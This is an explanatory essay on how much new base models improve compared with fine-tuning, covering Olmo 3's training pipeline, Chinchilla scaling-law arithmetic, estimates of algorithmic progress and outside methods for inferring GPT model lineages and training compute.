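# How much each new base model improves, what fine-tuning adds, and what this means for the leading AI developer's advantage

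## What a base model is and how it becomes a product

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, which their developers make in two steps. The first is pretraining, a long and very expensive run over an enormous body of text and code that produces a base model. A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, because some text on the web, such as exam papers, lists one question after another. The second step, fine-tuning, turns the base model into the assistant that people use. Laboratories call this step post-training and often repeat it several times on one base model. Knowing how much each step contributes to a product's ability helps in judging how far ahead the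 leading developer is and how long its lead may last.

### From web text to a base model

The big commercial developers publish little about how they train their models. The most complete public record is of the training of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by commercial standards, so the proportions below may not hold for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

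Pretraining starts from random parameters. The network reads a stretch of text and gives probabilities for each next token, and an algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual token more likely. For this stage, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, assembled 5.9 trillion tokens: 76 percent from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs, 7 percent from computer code, and most of the rest from mathematical web pages. They began with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. By learning to predict tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some capacity for reasoning. Pretraining also uses most of the compute. Ettinger and colleagues report that the base model took over 90 percent of their overall compute. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that pretraining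 alone took 90 to 95 percent of the operations used to train the base model.

Towards the end, developers switch to smaller and more carefully chosen data. This is usually called mid-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. That paper uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically one that mixes code, mathematics and instruction-style text into general text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also includes changes to the learning rate (the size of the nudges) and training on longer documents.

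The effect can be large for the outlay. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the team did two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each and averaged the resulting parameters. The model's average on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.4 to 69.7, and its average on coding tests from 29.8 to 39.7, for less than 4 percent of the tokens that pretraining had taken. (A further 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, then stretched the text the model can handle at once to some 65,000 tokens, and the mathematics score slipped back to 61.4.)

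Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training. This blurs the line between base models and fine-tuned ones. Some of the improvement that an outsider would credit to a better base model comes from the kind of data used in fine-tuning. A developer can also put an old base model through another round of mid-training, which makes it hard to say whether the result is a new base model.

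### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to produce such responses. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.25 million of these examples, roughly 70% of them on mathematics, science or code. Other models wrote most of the responses, and the team drew heavily on reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two openly available Chinese models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is one of the main ways a trailing developer can catch up. Supervised fine-tuning is much less effective at teaching a model new facts. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) calls learning new knowledge from small collections of text after pretraining "highly data-inefficient".

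Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In the original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the responses, and a second model trained on their judgements scores new ones. Developers first used preference tuning to make assistants polite, helpful and willing to refuse some requests. The Olmo 3 team also used it to improve their model's ability. Training the model to imitate more reasoning from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, had started to make it worse. It improved when they paired the same reasoning with poorer responses and used the pairs for preference tuning.

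In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number or running the code against tests. The algorithm then raises the probability of whatever led to the attempts that passed. The training data consist of problems and checkers, with no responses to imitate. Because the attempts come from the model itself, people disagree about whether this training can teach the model to do anything it could not already do.

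Fine-tuning the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 9 days in total, compared with about 47 days for pretraining, mid-training and the long-document phase combined.

After that the parameters stay fixed, but the product's performance still depends on how the developer runs the model. Software around the model, often called a harness, lets it search the web, run code or keep notes over a long task. Developers can also vary the inference compute, which is the computation the model uses while answering. A long chain of reasoning uses more compute than a quick reply and often produces better answers to hard problems. Some products now adjust the amount automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), for example, presents GPT-5 as a single system that replies at once to some requests and reasons at length about others, with a separate Pro version for still longer reasoning.

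### How to measure a base model

A base model predicts tokens, so the natural test is how well it predicts text that it did not train on. The standard measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the recipe: look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

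log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model gives three actual tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386, which add up to 2.303. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.768. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.15, so on average the model did as well as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales. A fall of only 0.1 in log-perplexity means that the model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) has risen by about 10.5 percent.

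The loss per token is hard to interpret without knowing the text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer makes longer tokens, the model has more to predict in each one, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. One remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. If the three tokens above took up 12 bytes, their total loss of 2.303 is 3.32 bits, or 0.28 bits per byte. We can compare this figure with one from a model that uses another tokenizer, provided both models read the same text.

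Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* he published the company's own results on its internal code. He also points out that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, since text is never fully predictable, and that chain-of-thought reasoning brings "a drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering perplexity.

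Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4 × 10²³ for OLMo 2 13B, with its 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion pretraining tokens. Training compute alone understates progress because methods and data also improve, so effective compute multiplies it by the gain in efficiency. For example, if a new training recipe reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the operations, a run of 10²⁴ operations with the new recipe has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ relative to the old one.

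### Why version numbers are a poor guide

A new version number on a product doesn't always mean a new base model. For example, after releasing Olmo 3 Think, the Olmo team continued the reinforcement learning run on the 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (the chips that do the training). They released the result, which had the same base model, as Olmo 3.1 Think. The score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

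Commercial developers do this too. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training, and that a bigger base model was still to come. GPT-4.5, by contrast, was a larger model than GPT-4. Its name suggested only half a step, but Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, argued that it was GPT-4's real successor. OpenAI released a product named GPT-5 later that year.

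One version number can also cover several models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has separate entries for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, and GPT-5 Pro, and it notes the reasoning setting at which it tested each. A new version number may therefore reflect a new base model, a new round of fine-tuning, a smaller model or more time spent on each answer. A base-model generation is the step from one newly pretrained base model to the next, whatever the products are called. Outsiders usually have to infer when a developer has moved to a new base model.

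### The question, and two views of it

When a product beats its predecessor, the gain comes from a better base model, better fine-tuning, more inference compute, or some interaction among them. Interactions make it hard to say how much each contributed. Suppose an old product scores 40 on a test and its successor scores 75. The new base with the old fine-tuning would score 50, and the old base with the new fine-tuning would score 55. If we add the new base first, it contributes 10 points and fine-tuning contributes 25. If we add the new fine-tuning first, it contributes 15 and the base contributes 20. Both calculations are valid, because 10 of the 35 points appear only when both changes are made together. Outsiders normally see only the scores of the two finished products.

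The effect of later training probably depends on the model it starts from. According to Interconnects, bigger base models can absorb a wider range of changes in fine-tuning. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the value of a training example as dependent on the base model and its current state. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on hard, unfamiliar problems, with the same compute.

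How a rival can catch up depends on where the leader's advantage comes from. If it comes from the base model, the rival needs a comparable cluster of chips and months of pretraining, or a more efficient method. Better fine-tuning looks easier to copy, at least for a rival that already has a comparable base model, which can hire people who know the methods or train its model on the leader's outputs. An advantage in inference compute lasts only until the rival has both the chips and the paying customers to use as much compute on each answer. If the advantage comes from how the base model and fine-tuning work together, a rival that copies the fine-tuning onto a weaker base model will gain only part of it.

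One of two broad views in the field about where capability comes from is that fine-tuning mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. The best-known statement of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". It comes from a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which showed that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model good at following instructions. Pachocki similarly describes pretraining a model and then using prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to "elicit the latent capabilities". Interconnects compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, which a team fixes at the start of the year and then spends the season improving around. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. So fine-tuning gains can be large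 even on this view.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the claim precise. They define a task's complexity at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, then ask how short the program can be if it can use a model's parameters. Either camp could cite their results. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong results from open models. But on checkpoints that had only been pretrained, the best results typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude.

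The other view is that fine-tuning now creates much of a model's capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that pretraining loss misses "at least half the picture". He credits OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Others point to experiments in which a model picks up a skill during fine-tuning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, separately and withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings.

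Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a capability to already be in the base model. A base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has the solution in some sense, though no user would ever see it. Qu thinks the question can only be answered for a particular base model and task, and would first measure whether the model produces whole solutions within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out the separate steps. The two views still lead to different forecasts. If fine-tuning can only draw out what is in the base model, a rival with a weaker one will reach a limit that no amount of fine-tuning can overcome. If fine-tuning creates capability, the developer with the best base model may not have the best product.

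## Scaling experiments on what compute, data and methods buy in pretraining

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it uses small models to predict how the large one will perform. In a scaling-law experiment, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss, fit a curve to the results and extend it to sizes that nobody has trained yet. Because the training recipe stays the same throughout, these experiments provide the clearest evidence of how much extra compute improves a base model.

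### The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law, which means that ten times the compute always lowers the loss by the same percentage, about 11 percent with their exponent of 0.050. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger, so that ten times the compute would go to a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Many of the large models that followed trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whether they had 175 billion or 530 billion parameters.

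Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that, as the compute budget grows, the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens rise at about the same rate. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A smaller model can train on more tokens with the same compute, so they had to balance model size against the amount of data. For each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the size with the lowest loss was the best for that budget.

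Hoffmann and colleagues say Kaplan's team got a different answer partly because it used the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Most of the team's models were also much smaller. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites later work that traces much of the difference to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, and its own checks support the DeepMind rule.

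DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind had used to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

The Chinchilla team also fitted a formula to its results:

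L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the final loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. A / N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B / D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They apply to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so another developer would have to fit its own.

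No theory guarantees that the curve continues. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is unclear why the loss follows a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their results at high compute.

### What 100 times the compute buys

Take Chinchilla as the starting point, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. The two penalties are

406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083

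410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163

and the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Now raise parameters and tokens tenfold each, to 700 billion and 14 trillion. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it rises 100 times. The first penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, which is 2.19, and the second by 10^0.28, which is 1.91:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

So 100 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.12, or 6 percent. Most of the original 1.94 is irreducible, though, and the part that a better model could remove falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. The loss is also an average over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase. A small fall in the average can therefore reflect a large improvement on the few tokens that depend on knowing a fact or getting a calculation right.

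Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives some idea of how such a difference affects benchmark scores. The formula puts Gopher at 1.99 and Chinchilla at 1.94, a gap of only 0.06 before rounding. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6 percent. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, the average rose from 54.4 to 65.1 percent.

The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the DeepMind results from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original constants fitted the data poorly and implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. One of the DeepMind researchers confirmed that the main cause of the error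 was that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added to the error.

With the unrounded new constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89, a fall of 0.09 instead of 0.12. The two fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, which has data points nearby, but differ more for a model trained with 100 times as much compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) adds that the starting values in the standard fitting procedure are "entirely heuristic".

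Whether the curve includes an irreducible term matters even more. The power law of Kaplan and colleagues has no such term, so it would predict that a hundredfold increase in compute lowers a loss of 1.94 to 1.54, well below the lowest loss that either Chinchilla fit allows. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and tokenizers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the irreducible term. With the term included, the survey gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the reducible part of the loss, which again means that 100 times the compute roughly halves that part.

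### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast for a commercial model. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate and shows the match on a graph, but does not state the error.

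The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct code on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. This time it used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest.

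The method could not predict some skills. If small models almost never solve a problem, there is no reliable success rate to extrapolate. Success on a single problem can also fall as models grow, even when the average rises. OpenAI's clearest example is Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Accuracy had been falling as models got larger, but GPT-4 did very well, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

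The small models and GPT-4 shared a training method, so the forecast is good evidence that a developer can predict how more compute will change a model's loss if little else changes. But developers usually also improve the method and the data when they train a new base model.

### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on standard sets of text. They then added publication year to the Chinchilla formula, so that a later model performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so compute efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

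Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods brought a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, although nine years at 2.7 times a year would give only about 7,600. The compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold over the same period, so they credit compute with 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in prediction and better methods with 5 to 40 percent. They attribute 93 percent of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3 to larger models and more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about five times a year, which is still faster than the central estimate of 2.7 times for methods.

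Estimating this from past models has a serious problem, because the laboratories with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, while the formula assumes that everyone's methods are equally good in any given year. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, concedes that the true growth rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

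Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate factors gives 21.7, but making the changes together increased the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, because their effects overlap.

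Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. When they extend the curves to the compute of 2023, they can account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. They attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's.

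If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions came from using a few inventions with more and more compute. A follower that knows all the leader's methods but has fewer chips would get less out of them. But the evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI commented that an earlier version of the paper made a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

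Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates efficiency from scores instead of loss. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it found that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Anson Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though this includes fine-tuning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rate of 3.2 times a year, close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining. That rate is inferred from the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

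### Is it the methods or the data?

Ho and colleagues say that their 2024 statistical model can't distinguish better algorithms from better data. A language model that needs less compute may have a better design or may have trained on cleaner text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the gains come mostly from data, and suggested training old and new versions side by side to find out.

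A 2026 experiment compared model recipes and training text from 2019 to 2025. For each year, the researchers chose one openly published recipe, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered selection from the whole web). They trained every recipe on every collection with the same tokenizer, looked for the best model size at each compute budget, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Loss would have been a poor measure because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data.

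At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data multiplied compute efficiency by 12.0, and six years of better recipes multiplied it by 3.7. The researchers also found that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact in their effect on benchmark scores, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation. The compute savings, however, seem to overlap. If they multiplied, the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data would be about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, but the measured combined gain of 1.57 times per year comes to only about 15 times over six years.

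The main doubt is whether these results hold for frontier models. The experiment's largest compute budget was about 40,000 times smaller than that of OLMo 2 13B, itself a small model by commercial standards. Poor text hurts small models more because they have little capacity to spare, whereas a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many advances in model design also matter mainly at large scale, for instance by keeping a long run on thousands of chips stable. Such an advance helps very little at 10¹⁹ operations, although the large run might fail without it. Both points suggest that the experiment overstates how much of the improvement at the frontier comes from data.

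It also leaves out text written by other models and by paid experts, which could have the opposite effect. The choice of benchmark also affected the results. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText on questions that mostly test ordinary English.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
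| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many benchmarks | about 6× | |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Crossed recipes and data, 2026 | Ten easy benchmarks, very small models | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
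| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's guess, including fine-tuning | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them makes little sense. For pretraining alone, a range of two- to sixfold gains per year seems reasonable. The lower numbers come mostly from experiments too small to capture gains that appear at larger scale.

### From loss to test scores

Test scores improve unevenly as a model's loss falls. Suppose a task needs 50 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time completes the task 0.5 percent of the time, since 0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.005. At 95 percent per token it succeeds 7.7 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. The model improves steadily on each token, but its score on a pass-or-fail test stays near zero and then rises sharply.

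The choice of metric can remove the jump. The negative logarithms of those three success rates are 5.3, 2.6 and 0.5, each 50 times the loss on a single token. This helps explain why OpenAI forecast the logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval. The logarithm is easier to forecast, but users still want to know whether the program runs.

On most benchmarks, the score follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. It stays near the level of guessing, climbs, and then flattens out near the maximum. The same fall in loss can therefore raise the score a lot on one test and not at all on another. Without worked examples, Gopher scored 52.8 percent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and Chinchilla scored 67.0 percent. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, both scored 81.8 percent. In college mathematics, Chinchilla scored 32 percent and Gopher 37 percent, neither far above the 25 percent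 expected from guessing among four choices.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted such S-curves directly to pretraining compute, without using loss. They used six benchmarks and about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of compute, they estimated a score near the top of what models had reached, because a typical score would reflect many badly tuned models. They then tested curves fitted to older models on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks the curves held up, and the share of newer models that fell under them was predicted with an error below 2 percent. In mathematics the curve kept rising over time, so newer models did better than older ones with the same pretraining compute.

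This is encouraging for forecasters, but the scores were measured after fine-tuning, so the curves show what a given amount of pretraining makes possible with the fine-tuning methods of the day. The rise in mathematics may come from better fine-tuning or from more mathematics in the pretraining data, and we can't tell which from the curves.

### Applying the curves to a real generation

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI historically raised training compute by around 100 times with each whole-number GPT generation, with GPT-5 as the exception. The worked example therefore covers about one such step, with the recipe held fixed. Suppose instead that methods improve by 2.7 times a year and the step takes two and a half years. Methods are then about 12 times as efficient by the end, so effective compute rises about 1,200 times. With the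 exponent of 0.154, this cuts the reducible loss to a third, and the loss ends up at about 1.77, compared with 1.81 when the recipe is fixed. Of the total fall of 0.16, compute contributes 0.12 if we add it first and about 0.09 if we add the better methods first. Compute contributes more in both cases, but the methods' contribution is too large to ignore.

Real models depart from these assumptions. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, using the whole hundredfold increase in compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model on more text gives a predicted loss of 1.91, against 1.89 for the balanced increase, and requires 140 trillion tokens. The DeepMind runs used less than one pass through the data, so the formula does not cover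 a developer that runs short of text and has to repeat it. Training a new base model on a different mix of data may also improve its loss much more on one kind of text than on another.

The estimates of progress in methods are probably more useful than the formula for judging a developer's lead. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present base model once its methods are ten times as efficient as the leader's are now. If it starts with equally good methods and improves them at Ho and colleagues' central rate, this takes about 28 months (15 to 48 months across their confidence interval). It would take longer if the largest gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues think. A follower that can buy more chips or train on the leader's outputs would need less time.

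## Outside estimates of compute and of which products share a base model

To apply the scaling curves to a real product, a forecaster has to know how much compute went into its base model and whether that base model is new. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in 2020 but has kept the sizes of its later flagship models secret. Outsiders therefore rely on the products' behaviour and prices, remarks by staff, and leaks. Each of these can mislead, so a conclusion based on only one is weak.

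### How outsiders trace a base model

The tokenizer is the easiest thing to check. A developer settles the list of tokens before pretraining, because the network learns separate parameters for each one. If a product splits text into different tokens from its predecessor, it very probably has a new base. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, which is good evidence that GPT-4o did not reuse GPT-4's base. A shared tokenizer is much weaker evidence of a shared base, since developers often keep one for years. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer, according to a statement by the head of Microsoft AI that Mowshowitz quotes, although OpenAI did not train the model.

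When two products use the same tokenizer, their glitch tokens can help show whether they share a base model. Glitch tokens are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model never learned how to use them. A model asked to repeat one may produce an unrelated word. Which tokens fail depends on the training text, so models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text tend to have different glitch tokens. The comparison is better at detecting a change of training text than a change of base, because two bases trained separately on the same text may fail on many of the same tokens. Later training can also repair some failures in an old base, which can make it look like a new one.

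Another method is to give a model multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days and plot the share of correct answers by date. With eight choices, guessing gets 12.5 percent right, so the model's knowledge stops roughly where accuracy falls to about that level. Products whose knowledge stops at the same date may share a base model. Such tests suggest that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 use GPT-4o's base model, or at least its training data, with some later text added, and that GPT-5.2 has a different base.

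People keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered and a model's cutoff may seem earlier than it is. Mid-training is a bigger problem because it can move an old base model's cutoff by a year if the added text is recent. GPT-5.2 could be an example. Isshiki (一色) reports in *GPT-5.2登場*, a Japanese article on the launch, that the cutoff moved from September 2024 to August 2025, which fits both a new base model and an old one with newer text added.

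A shared cutoff is just as ambiguous. For all of Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 on, knowledge of events seems to run out around the end of 2025, even though Claude Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026. The models may come from one pretraining run, or Anthropic may have trained several models of different sizes on the same collection of text, so any account of their lineage is a guess.

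Prices hint at a model's size, because a larger model needs more computation for every token. GPT-5.2 cost about 40 percent more than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. But a price also includes a profit margin, and a company can charge more because a product is better. Speed is no more reliable a guide. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produces tokens as fast as GPT-5.4 did, which suggests that the model did not grow, despite its higher price. But a larger model running on newer chips could explain both the price and the speed.

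Remarks by staff are the best evidence when they are specific. The podcast CoRecursive quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling GPT-5.5 (codenamed Spud) "a new base, a new pre-train". Statements about hardware are vaguer. *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, which Eassa wrote for Nvidia, says that GPT-5.2 was "trained and deployed" on systems including Nvidia's Hopper chips and its newer GB200 racks, which could refer to any stage of training. Nvidia and OpenAI made a similar statement about GPT-5.5 and a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, but SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says that this cluster was used only for reinforcement learning.

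Leaks can contain details that no test would reveal, such as the number of chips in a training run. They can also be wrong or out of date, and codenames make them hard to match to products. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies GPT-5.5 as the model codenamed Spud. Some observers decided that GPT-5.5 had to be a different, smaller model, because its price was moderate and it came out only a month after the press reported, in March 2026, that Spud had just finished pretraining.

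### How much compute each generation took

Estimating GPT-3's training compute takes only the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the training run took around 3 × 10²³ operations.

Outsiders have to estimate GPT-4's training compute from the hardware used. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, that put the training run at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so 25,000 of them could do 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. But chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The run would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips averaged a third of their maximum speed, and 3.2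 × 10²⁵ if they averaged half. So even if the leak is exactly right, the true figure could be 50% higher than the lower estimate.

On the lower figure, GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of around 100 times per whole-number generation. The two releases were 34 months apart, so compute grew by a factor of about 4.4 a year.

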